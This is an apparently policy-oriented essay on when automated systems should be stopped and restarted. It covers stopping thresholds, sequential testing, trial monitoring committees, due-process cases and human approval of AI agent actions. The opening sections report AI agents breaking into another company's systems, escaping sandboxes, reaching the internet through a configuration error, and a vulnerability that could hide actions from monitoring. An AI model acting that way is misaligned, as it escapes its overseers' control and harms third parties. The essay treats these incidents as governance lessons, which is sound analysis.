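When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face detected and stopped them without knowing where they came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. It then suspended research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, though it soon restored a more limited way to run code.

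OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, or training with reward signals, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons the company gave were the attack and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities.

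The pauses were consistent with OpenAI's commitment to slow or stop work on "systems we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard", and OpenAI cites the July attack as an example of acting on it. However, OpenAI itself decides whether it can sufficiently safeguard a system, and the commitment does not require a pause of any particular length or an outside opinion before work resumes.

OpenAI's August rules for its own staff are more specific. If its monitoring system raises a top-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it watches.

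On 20 September, OpenAI discovered that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company contained the incident and again paused training of its most capable models. The August changes were supposed to prevent a single failure from opening a route to the internet, so either they did not work as intended or OpenAI had not yet applied them everywhere.

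OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. Frontier training now has no internet access and uses stored copies of web pages, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*.

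The public did not learn until 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. The day before, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

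OpenAI could pause its own work without legal authority and on evidence that no outsider had seen. Its pauses were therefore easier to start than a government order, and its decisions to end them were harder to challenge. Anthropic could dispute the June directive and press for its removal, but Hugging Face, which had suffered the July attack, had no recognised right to object when OpenAI restarted training.

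In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the arrangement. Such evaluators could check a company's account of a pause while it was happening, but they could not prolong the pause unless the company or a law gave them that power.

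## What evidence should trigger a stop, and when a system may restart

Anyone with the power to stop a system usually has to decide before all the facts are known. A city, for example, could mistakenly stop benefits software that works properly or leave harmful software running. If it stops the software on weaker evidence, it will make the first mistake more often and the second less often.

A simple rule weighs the two mistakes against each other. Stop the system if

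p × H > C

where p is the probability that the system is harmful, H is the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C is the cost of the interruption. Dividing both sides by H gives p > C ÷ H, so a stop needs less evidence when the harm is severe or the interruption is cheap.

Suppose the city's software ends 2,000 benefit claims a month, and the city tolerates a wrongful termination rate of 2%. Officials fear the rate has risen to 5%, which would mean 60 more wrongful terminations a month. If each costs a family $10,000 in arrears and moving costs, H is $600,000 for a month's delay. Caseworkers could make the decisions that month, with a 2% error rate, for $60,000 in overtime, which is C. C ÷ H is 0.1, so the city should stop the software if there is more than a 10% chance that the rate has reached 5%.

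The threshold for stopping the software depends heavily on what replaces it. If the caseworkers made mistakes 4% of the time, stopping the software would prevent only a third of the extra harm, and the threshold would rise to 30%. The rule also puts a price on losing a home, and it leaves out the extra value of waiting when a decision cannot be undone.

### Nine errors in 200 cases

An auditor reviews a random sample of 200 terminations and finds nine wrongful ones. At a 2% error rate, she would expect four. The probability of finding nine or more is

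P(X ≥ 9) = 1 − Σ C(200, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(200−k), summed from k = 0 to 8, ≈ 0.02

An audit of sound software would therefore look this bad about one time in fifty. The city can't conclude from this alone that the software is 98% likely to be faulty, because that chance also depends on how likely the result would be with faulty software and how likely a fault seemed before the audit.

An audit would find exactly nine errors 12.8% of the time if the error rate were 5% and 1.3% of the time if it were 2%, so this result is about ten times as likely if the rate has risen to 5%. If officials had put the chance of a fault at 5% before the audit, they should now put it at about 35% and stop the software. If they had put it at 1%, they should now put it at about 9%, which is just below the threshold, so they should leave the software running and audit more cases.

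Two reasonable officials could read the same audit and disagree about whether to stop the system, and the one who bought the software probably started out more confident in it. Agreeing before the audit on what would trigger a stop avoids this argument. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a questionnaire for an organisation's leaders on what would cause them to shut a system down and what risk thresholds they have set.

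### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The one-in-fifty figure holds for a single audit. A city that audits every month gives chance more opportunities to produce a bad result.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* calculates how often they would find a difference between two identical treatments if they applied a 5% threshold at every look. The false-alarm rate is 14% with five looks at the accumulating data, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty, and a false alarm is certain if the looks never end. The rate is higher when each check uses a fresh sample, because the checks then share no data. Five separate audits at a 5% threshold would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵).

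Trials correct for this with stopping boundaries, which set a stricter threshold for each look so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. The AKIKI trial, on when to start kidney support in intensive care, planned three analyses. According to *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, the thresholds were 0.15% after 90 deaths, 1.81% after 180 and 4.37% after 270. This pattern, named after O'Brien and Fleming, makes it very hard to stop a trial on a few early results. The correction raised the number of patients needed only from 546 to 560. The Pocock boundary instead applies the same strict threshold at every look, so it allows an early stop more readily but requires stronger evidence at the final analysis.

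Companies that test two versions of a website can use the same correction. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false-alarm rates above 8% when results were checked twice without correction, and above 11% when they were checked four times. O'Brien–Fleming boundaries kept the rates close to 5%.

The city can also correct for repeated audits by raising its trigger. The table assumes that it audits 200 fresh cases every month.

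| Wrongful terminations that trigger a stop | Chance of a false alarm within a year (true rate 2%) | Chance of catching the fault in a given month (true rate 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 22% | 67% |
| 10 or more | 9% | 55% |
| 11 or more | 3% | 42% |

With a trigger of 11, the city would have almost no false alarms but would miss a serious fault in most months. It can reduce both errors only by collecting more evidence. If it audited 600 cases and stopped at 21 wrongful terminations, a single audit would give a false alarm about 1% of the time and catch the fault about 97% of the time.

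### Data monitoring committees

A clinical trial's sponsor, often a drug company or a university, usually has an interest in the result. Many sponsors therefore appoint a data monitoring committee to examine the results while the trial is running. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes the committee as independent of the sponsor. The committee sees unblinded data, which show how patients on each treatment are doing, and advises the sponsor to continue, change or end the trial. US regulations require such a committee only for emergency research on patients who cannot consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials FDA Draft Guidance Released* (2024).

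The members combine statistical skill with knowledge of the condition. The CAIRO6 trial of bowel cancer treatment appointed a surgeon, a cancer specialist and a statistician. ASSURED, a trial of psychological help for people who self-harm, appointed a statistician, a mental health practitioner and a representative of people who use the services, according to *Improving outcomes in adult patients who self-harm*.

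Sponsors have two reasons not to judge the interim data themselves. A sponsor that hopes a treatment works may dismiss early signs of harm as bad luck. Researchers who know which treatment is ahead may also recruit or treat patients differently, which spoils the comparison. *The coArtHA trial* specifies that only the committee could see unblinded results on the safety and effectiveness of the blood pressure treatment being tested.

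Some committees use fixed thresholds for stopping a trial. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* states that CAIRO6 would end after its first analysis if major complications were at least 20% higher in the experimental group, or if fewer than half of that group completed the planned surgery. ASSURED had no formal stopping criteria. *Community health and medical provision* states that the committee for CHAMPION, a trial of newborn health, would apply a statistical boundary but also consider the balance of risks and benefits and evidence from elsewhere. A fixed threshold is harder to explain away, but a committee with some discretion can respond to a harm that nobody foresaw.

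The committee usually only gives advice. In CAIRO6, the steering committee made the final decision, but it had to send the advice to the ethics committee and report any part it did not follow. A city could copy this without giving up control of its software. A statistician, a welfare adviser and a former claimant could review the audits, and the city could reject their advice to stop only if it notified the ombudsman and published its reasons.

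### How deployed software differs from a trial

A trial has a control group, a planned end and a main outcome chosen in advance. Benefits software seldom has any of these.

Without a control group, the city can compare the software's error rate only with a limit it chose itself. If caseworkers working alone wrongly end 6% of claims, stopping software that wrongly ends 5% would lead to more errors. The city could measure the caseworkers' error rate by sending a random tenth of claims to caseworkers who cannot see the software's output.

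The usual stopping boundaries assume a limited number of looks at the data, but software may run for years with no set end date. Anytime-valid tests solve this problem. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) explains that such a test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, even if the data never stop arriving.

In a simple version, the city starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 2.5 for each wrongful termination (5% ÷ 2%) and by about 0.97 for each correct one (95% ÷ 98%), and it stops the software if the score reaches 20. If the true error rate is 2%, the score has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. Nine errors in 200 cases give a score of about 10, so the city would keep auditing, but another error in the next few cases would trigger a stop. The city can check as often as it likes, but it needs stronger evidence to stop the software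 than it would with a single audit.

This test might also never alert the city to a true rate of 3%, even though that exceeds the tolerance, because the score tends to drift downwards at that rate. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* describes a similar weakness in the sequential test that Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, which can continue indefinitely when the true value lies between the two values it compares.

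Choosing the main outcome is harder. Tenants might care most about evictions, the city about wrongful terminations and a doctor about missed medication. If the city tests ten unrelated harms at a 5% threshold, it has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. It could set strict triggers for one or two severe harms and treat signs of the others as reasons to investigate. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that harmless changes should not trigger a costly intervention. For instance, an increase in young applicants is not a reason to stop the software unless its errors also increase.

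Software also changes while it runs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating monitoring thresholds on a schedule and after major changes. This is sensible, but an operator that sets its own thresholds can loosen them whenever it gets close to one. The monitoring committee should therefore have to approve any change to the thresholds.

An alarm alone does not stop a system. *CENTRY* (2026) reviews recent monitoring methods and finds that they track risk without adjusting the system they monitor.

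### Who has to prove what

The parties may dispute the audit. The supplier might claim that four of the nine terminations were correct, while tenants' lawyers argue that the auditor missed people who never replied to her letters. Whoever bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence does not settle the dispute.

On a precautionary view, once there is a credible sign of serious harm, the operator should have to show that the system is safe, because the operator has the data and chose to take the risk, and the people affected are least able to bear a delay. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis object that nobody can prove a system completely safe. Even an audit that finds no errors in 200 cases is compatible with a true error rate of 1.5%. They add that stopping a system also creates risks, so a rule that requires proof of safety before any action could forbid stopping it too.

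Two American cases that Perez discusses show the strengths of each position. In March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, before investigators had established a cause. China and the European regulator had acted sooner. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government replaced the order with one that had the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

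The aircraft shared a design, so two crashes were evidence about all of them, but the rigs differed, so an accident on one was weaker evidence about the others. Software is usually more like the aircraft, because every customer may run the same code. But if the supplier fitted it to different records or set different thresholds for each city, an error in one city is weaker evidence about another.

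US courts require fairly strong evidence for a temporary halt. Under a 2008 Supreme Court decision, claimants must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. In the city's example, a 10% chance of serious harm was enough to justify a stop on cost-benefit grounds, but a court applying the legal test might leave the software running even if the chance were 35%. Courts have some reason to be stricter because they can't easily check a claimant's estimate of the probability of harm. A regulator with access to the audits doesn't need to be as strict.

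With a temporary order like the one in the Clean Air Act, the burden of proof could instead shift as the case proceeds. To issue the order, a regulator would need only a credible sign of serious harm, such as an audit result above the agreed trigger. The operator would then have to produce its records and answer the evidence by a deadline. If it withheld the records, the regulator could assume they were unfavourable. To extend the halt, the regulator would have to show that the harm was more likely than not.

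Present AI law mostly leaves companies to judge what evidence should trigger a stop. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers must suspend use when they have reason to believe a system poses a risk, but Perez notes that the act gives them no independent means of finding one. In the forty instruments he surveyed, he found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated company's own judgement. Korea's covers imminent harm to life or body, and Vietnam's lets the authorities suspend an older system that they judge likely to cause serious harm. He proposes that deployers should get the provider's test records, and that regulators who receive credible evidence from a deployer should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a set time.

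### When stopping does harm

A stopped system can still be dangerous. On the night of 5 July 2013, a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold the train without its air brakes. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. The emergency rules that followed dealt mainly with how crews must secure a train after it stops.

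A payment system needs similar care. Suppose the city's software also sends rent payments to 20,000 tenants, and switching it off would delay every payment. If each tenant owed a $100 late fee, C would rise by $2 million and exceed H. The rule would forbid a stop even if the city were certain that the error rate was 5%. If the city wanted to keep the software running, it would also have little reason to prepare a fallback, because not having one would be its best argument against stopping. The South African government used a similar argument to defend its grant checks.

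As a fallback, the city could keep last month's payment list outside the software and have its bank repeat those payments during a stop. Some people whose circumstances had changed would get too much or too little, but the city could correct most of these errors later. The cost of a stop would drop back towards $60,000, and a modest probability of harm would again be enough to justify one. The city should rehearse the switch before launch and periodically afterwards, because payment lists go out of date and caseworkers forget procedures they never use.

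Perez would make such preparation a legal duty for hospitals, banks and utilities. They would have to maintain a defined minimum service, such as triaging patients, authorising payments or supplying water, but would not have to restore normal service at once. He finds no such duty in the AI laws or in existing rules on business continuity. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would, however, have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

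### Restarting

The operator has to prepare for a restart before it stops the system, because a careless shutdown can destroy evidence that investigators need. For example, cutting the power may corrupt the logs. The city should preserve the software version that was running, the data it used, and a record of each decision with the name of the person affected. Of the American proposals that Perez examined, only the AI Kill Switch Act would require a developer to preserve the model and its operating records. A Chinese regulation on humanlike chatbots requires providers to keep records when a major security threat makes them limit or stop a service.

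Before it restarts the software, the city should reopen past cases, beginning with those of people at risk of eviction, because repairing the code does not restore anyone's benefits.

In aviation, the clearest model for restarting a system, an operator must prove that the specific danger is gone. The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after approving a software change and new training, and each aircraft had to complete the required corrections before its next flight. After two battery incidents in January 2013, airlines had to modify the Boeing 787's battery system by an approved method before resuming flights. Perez points out that neither order set a return date or waited for the accident investigation to finish.

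The city could get similar proof by running the repaired software on claims while caseworkers make the actual decisions. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below 2%, an auditor would have to find no errors in 149 cases, or at most six in 600. Four errors in 200 would not have justified stopping the software, but they would not justify restarting it either, because the burden of proof has moved to the operator. The city could then return a tenth of claims to the software and increase the share if audits kept finding few enough errors, much as Anthropic's models came back in stages.

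The body that ordered the stop should also approve the restart, or name someone independent to do so. If the operator alone decides, as Indiana's social services agency did, outsiders may learn only that the system is running again. Perez found no instrument that specifies who may authorise a restart or on what evidence. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that state, and the AI Kill Switch Act sets out a process for reviewing orders but no conditions for restarting.

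He recommends that each emergency order state the conditions for resumption, name who may certify that the operator has met them, and expire after a short period unless the regulator shows again that it is necessary. The expiry date protects the operator if the regulator never decides, but it could also let faulty software return because an official missed a deadline. A city could let orders expire only while the facts are in dispute. Once the regulator had confirmed the fault, the software would stay off until someone other than the supplier had tested the repair.

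## What makes a decision irreversible

A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects, or if undoing them would involve hardship or delay that the affected person cannot bear. A decision can be irreversible without causing death or destruction, because some people cannot wait long for a correction. How long someone can wait depends on her savings, her health and who else can help her.

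### Degrees of irreversibility

Some effects are physically impossible to undo. Nobody can give a disabled man the meals he missed last winter, or restore a deleted file that had no other copy.

Other effects can be undone, but doing so takes too much money or work. A worker might have to pay a lawyer $3,000 to recover a wrongful fine of $1,000. An agency may have to reread tens of thousands of files to find the people it wronged, and it will be tempted to put that off.

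Sometimes officials reverse a decision too late to help the person. *The Constitutional Minimum for the Termination of Welfare Benefits*, a 1969 law-review comment, describes a New York mother of four who lost her welfare payments because her landlady wrongly reported that her husband visited every night. She waited four months for the hearing she requested. Meanwhile, the family lost their apartment over unpaid rent, and the children lost weight and became ill because she could not buy enough food. In Indiana, an automated system cut off Omega Young, a cancer patient, after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died, according to *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece in The Contrarian.

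A decision can be reversible for one person and irreversible for another. A claimant with savings can wait four months for back pay, while one without savings may be evicted in the second month. A single reversibility rating for a whole system, which Canada's questionnaire asks departments to give, could therefore be wrong for the poorest claimants even if it is right for most.

### Commitments to a system

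A city can also commit itself to a system in a way that is hard to reverse. Suppose it dismisses its caseworkers, deletes the old case records and signs a ten-year contract for screening software. It can still restore any one tenant's payments, but it can't switch the software off without leaving thousands of claims undecided, so it has a strong reason to tolerate faults. Another city that rents the same software by the month could cancel it easily, but might still cause evictions while using it.

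These problems need different safeguards. A tenant needs the city to hear her before it stops her payments. The city needs a contract it can leave, records it can read without the supplier's help, and enough trained staff to take over.

Legal approvals can also tie an agency to a system, as happened with Arkansas's home-care algorithm, RUGS. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* says the federal Medicaid agency had approved the home-care programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reported that when Arkansas later faced a lawsuit over the algorithm, a federal official told the state it could not go back to letting nurses decide. The federal agency had approved no other method and would not approve one that relied on professional discretion.

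### The value of waiting

A simple cost-benefit analysis compares going ahead today with never going ahead. This comparison can mislead when a decision is irreversible and better information is on its way. A planner who leaves a valley wild can still build on it next year, but she can't restore the wilderness after building. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, demonstrated this problem and developed the idea of quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

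Suppose a system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 30% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 50. The expected value of deploying it now is

10 + 10 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

This beats never deploying it, which is worth 0. But suppose the city could wait one period and learn for certain whether the system is harmful. It would then deploy only a harmless system, and only for the second period:

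0.7 × 10 = 7

Waiting is therefore better by 2, even though the city gives up a period of benefits. If the city waited and learned nothing, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it would do better never to deploy, which is worth 0. The quasi-option value is the difference between waiting with the information and waiting without it, or 7 − 0 = 7.

A study that can miss harm is worth less. Suppose it reveals a harmful system with probability q and never raises a false alarm. If the city deploys whenever the study finds nothing, waiting is worth

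0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (1 − q) × (10 − 50) = 12q − 5

This exceeds 5 only if q is greater than 5/6, or about 83%. If the study catches three out of four harmful systems, waiting is worth only 4, so the city would do better to deploy at once.

For software, q may be low. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not the development went ahead. Ecologists can study an undeveloped valley, but many harms of software emerge only in use, so a city that holds off on deploying it may learn almost nothing by waiting.

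Running the software alongside caseworkers, as the city might before a restart, would reveal wrongful refusals, though not what happens to a family after one. A small trial would reveal some of that too. Suppose a trial on a tenth of claimants produces a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and shows whether the system is harmful. If the city then deploys only a harmless system, the plan is worth

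0.7 × (1 + 10) + 0.3 × (1 − 5) = 6.5

This is nearly as good as waiting for perfect information, and a city is more likely to be able to do it. But the people in the trial bear the risk for everyone else, so the city should protect them especially well, for instance by guaranteeing their rent during the trial.

The answer changes again if somebody can stop the harm. Suppose a harmful system costs 25 in each period instead of 50 at once, and the city notices and halts it after the first. Deploying now is worth

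0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (10 − 25) = 9.5

Waiting is still worth 7, so the city should deploy and watch closely. But if nobody halts a harmful system, it does 50 of harm over the two periods and deploying now is worth 5. The ability to stop it is therefore worth 4.5. If the chance of a timely halt is h, deploying now is worth 5 + 4.5h, which is more than waiting is worth only if h is above 4/9, or about 44%.

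Officials who say they can always turn a system off should therefore be able to show that they probably would. In the news reports that Perez studied, the system was stopped in about one in five incidents. At that rate, deploying now would be worth 5.9, and the city should wait. Perez's rate is only a rough guide to what a particular city would do.

In this arithmetic, a gain to taxpayers also cancels an equal loss to an evicted family. US constitutional law limits how far a government can justify such a loss by such a gain.

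### Goldberg and Mathews

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), welfare recipients challenged New York City's procedure for stopping their payments. A recipient got seven days' notice and could object in writing, but could appear before an official only at a hearing held after the payments had stopped. If she won that hearing, she received everything she was owed.

The Court held that the hearing had to come before the payments stopped. Stopping them during a dispute could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The search for food and shelter would also make it harder for him to fight the decision. State rules required a hearing within ten working days and a decision within twelve more, but officials conceded that they did not meet these limits.

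The hearing does not have to resemble a trial, but the agency must give its reasons in advance and let the recipient present her case in person and question the witnesses against her. She may bring a lawyer, though the state need not provide one. An impartial official must then decide and explain the decision.

In 1976, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Mathews v. Eldridge* that the government could stop disability benefits before a hearing. Courts now weigh three factors: how much the person stands to lose; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would reduce it; and the government's interest, including the cost of that safeguard.

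Back pay reverses a mistaken cutoff of benefits only for people who can get by until it arrives. Under the disability procedures in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a beneficiary who won the later hearing got full back pay. Welfare recipients in New York also got back pay, but they were less likely than disability beneficiaries to have something else to live on, because only welfare required recipients to be poor.

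### Home care in Arkansas

For about 17 years, nurses decided how many hours of help at home a disabled person in the Arkansas programme needed. From January 2016, software placed each person in one of 23 tiers, ranging from 6 to 81 hours a week, based on their answers to a 286-question assessment. Nurses could not move anyone to another tier.

The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes seven plaintiffs who said they had lost an average of 43% of their care hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with every daily activity, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Louella Jones went from 40 to 19. She testified that she had gone without food because she couldn't prepare meals, and had been left in soiled clothing. By the plaintiffs' count, the change cut hours for 47% of all beneficiaries and raised them for 43%.

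A federal judge had already ruled in 2016 that the state gave inadequate notice of the change, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). The seven sued in state court in January 2017, and within two weeks a judge temporarily barred the department from reassessing them or cutting their hours. The ruling came quickly for a court, but some of the cuts were already a year old.

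The state supreme court upheld the order that November. Under Arkansas law, harm is normally irreparable only if neither money nor a later court ruling can make up for it, and the court found that missed meals, baths and treatments met this standard. The plaintiffs also did not have to exhaust the department's own appeals before suing, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

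The ruling concerned a state law that requires agencies to give notice of new rules. It did not find the algorithm inaccurate or require a hearing under *Goldberg*. The department's notice mentioned a merger of two programmes and a pay rate but not the algorithm, which appeared only in the 242-page packet behind it. A letter to beneficiaries said they would "continue to receive the same services".

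*Goldberg*'s reasoning fits the case well, perhaps better than it fits welfare payments, since the state can repay money but can't go back and feed someone. However, a hearing would have done little good if the official could correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire but not change the hours attached to the tier. The *Mathews* test considers how much a further safeguard would help, and letting a nurse depart from the result would probably have helped more than a hearing. The state's interests in treating people consistently and keeping its federal approval weighed against giving nurses that discretion.

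The Arkansas Department of Human Services later proposed rules under which benefits continue automatically during an appeal unless the beneficiary opts out. This prevents much of the irreversible harm, but only for people who appeal.

### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to determine that people had committed fraud, often without human review. The agency then took their wages and tax refunds.

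The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency accused Grant Bauserman of fraud in December 2014 and demanded $19,910. He objected on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money. The plaintiffs alleged that the agency's questionnaires did not explain why it suspected them and went only to online accounts, which people who had stopped claiming benefits had little reason to check.

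Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong 93% of the time. That figure is still widely quoted, but it came from a partial review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 cases in which people had not appealed.

| How the agency had decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
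|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These rates concern fraud, not eligibility. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. The difference mattered because a fraud finding added penalties to the debt. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

Some of the other errors came from averaging. An interim release, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covered cases that staff had also handled. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages reported for a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in the first month of a quarter and then lost her job would appear to have earned about $460 in each of its 13 weeks, including the weeks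 when she truthfully claimed she had no work.

Under *Mathews*, the case for hearing people first looks strong even though many of them were not destitute. The risk of error was very high, and a posted letter explaining the accusation, with time to answer it, was an obvious and cheap safeguard. The agency had little reason to hurry, since some of the claims, including Bauserman's, had already ended. A right to appeal afterwards was a poor substitute, since appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the total.

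In Bauserman's case, the courts never decided whether MiDAS was constitutional. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court, taking the allegations as true, held by four votes to three that the plaintiffs could seek damages. The state settled for $20 million that October, seven years after the suit began (State of Michigan, 2022). An earlier ruling on filing deadlines had excluded anyone whose money the agency first took before 9 March 2015, so some people had already lost the chance of compensation.

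Claimants fared worse in a federal case. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a due-process claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that the state had taken their property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the court ruled for the two supervisors still in the case. The software had targeted the four remaining plaintiffs but had not immediately deprived them of benefits, and they had not shown that the state's procedures broke any clearly established law.

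### Human approval before an AI agent acts

An AI agent can delete a database or send a payment within seconds. A common safeguard is to require human approval for such actions. The agent can read files and draft messages freely, but the program that runs it pauses before a deletion, payment or email, shows a person the proposed action, and continues only if that person approves. Like a stop command, the pause should not depend on the agent's cooperation, so it belongs in the software that holds the passwords.

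Asking a person to approve irreversible actions can fail as a safeguard because the program doesn't recognise an action as irreversible, or because the person approves a harmful one. Suppose, for illustration, that the program asks about 90% of harmful irreversible actions and the person rejects half of the ones it asks about. Together they would stop only 45% of harmful irreversible actions, so developers need to test both steps.

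Irreversible actions are hard to recognise because so much depends on the circumstances. Deleting a file is harmless if there is a backup. A program may classify suspending a payment as reversible because the payment can be restarted, but the claimant may lose her home first. Agents also work in long sequences. Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, two former officials who oppose a plan to run half of the United Arab Emirates' government services on such agents, warn that each decision builds on the last, which makes the cause of a harm hard to trace. A manager who sees only the final payment can't tell that the agent picked the wrong claimant ten steps earlier.

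Researchers know more about people who approve software's recommendations than about people who approve agents' actions. In Michigan, the agency reversed far fewer fraud findings when an investigator had been involved, though it still reversed 44% of those. The comparison is rough, since the investigators may have received easier cases and the figures leave out any accusations they dropped.

An approver also needs independent information to check a request against, as the call screeners in Allegheny County had. If the agent asks to close 300 accounts, the program could show the approver the names and balances from the database instead of the agent's summary. The program should ask rarely, because someone who approves 200 harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them.

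Developers can often make an otherwise irreversible action reversible. Software can keep deleted files for 30 days, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes and collect payments into a batch that a person reviews each evening. A mistake then does no lasting harm if somebody notices it in time, and people can concentrate on the few actions that nobody can delay or undo.

### When delay does the damage

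Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. The OECD notes that both the benefits a policy forgoes and the money spent on it may be irreversible. In the earlier example, waiting for perfect information was worth 7 and deploying now was worth 5. If waiting caused an irreversible loss of more than 2, perhaps because people went without care, the city should deploy now.

Arkansas officials used this argument in May 2018. A judge had barred the home-care algorithm until the department adopted it properly, and the department issued an emergency rule to keep using it. The ordinary process would have taken months, and a representative said the department would not "make thousands of people wait for life-changing services", as the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) reported. Kevin De Liban, the plaintiffs' lawyer, replied that the department wanted an emergency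 so that it could avoid public participation. A disability-rights group pointed out that the department had had since January 2017 to prepare.

The judge held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court overturned the ruling five to two, finding that the emergency rule complied with his order, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order*. The department was probably right that its clients could not wait, but it had caused much of the urgency itself by going 16 months without a lawful alternative.

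Delay also affects people differently. Someone who already receives care keeps it during a delay, while a new applicant goes without. Stopping the Arkansas algorithm for everyone could have taken hours of care away from the 43% who had gained them. The state could instead have applied the increases at once and held back each cut until a nurse had reviewed it and the person had been able to object.

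This would have cost more, and the state might never have recovered money spent on care that someone turned out not to need. That loss is also irreversible, but spread across all taxpayers, while a wrongful cut falls entirely on a person who may be unable to get out of bed. *Goldberg* weighed public money against a recipient's need in much the same way and decided for the recipient. New applicants have no payments to continue, so an agency would have to protect them differently, for instance by paying a provisional amount if it has not decided within a fixed number of days.

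## Consulting affected people before the decision

Holding a hearing before a city stops a tenant's payments protects her from a mistake in her own case, but it gives her no say over the software that flagged her, which the city may have bought two years earlier. To influence that purchase, tenants need a chance to speak before the city signs the contract.

### Notice, consent, appeal and shared control

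Officials sometimes say they have consulted people when they have only announced a decision or heard complaints about one. The table compares five arrangements for a city that wants to screen tenants' benefit claims.

| Arrangement | What a tenant can do | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn what the city will do | Often after the decision | The city |
| Consultation | Give her views on the plan | While the city can still change it | The city |
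| Consent | Refuse to let the software handle her claim | Before it does so | The tenant, for herself only |
| Appeal | Contest the result in her own case | After that result | A reviewer |
| Shared control | Help decide whether and how the city uses the software | Before and during use | The city and the tenants together |

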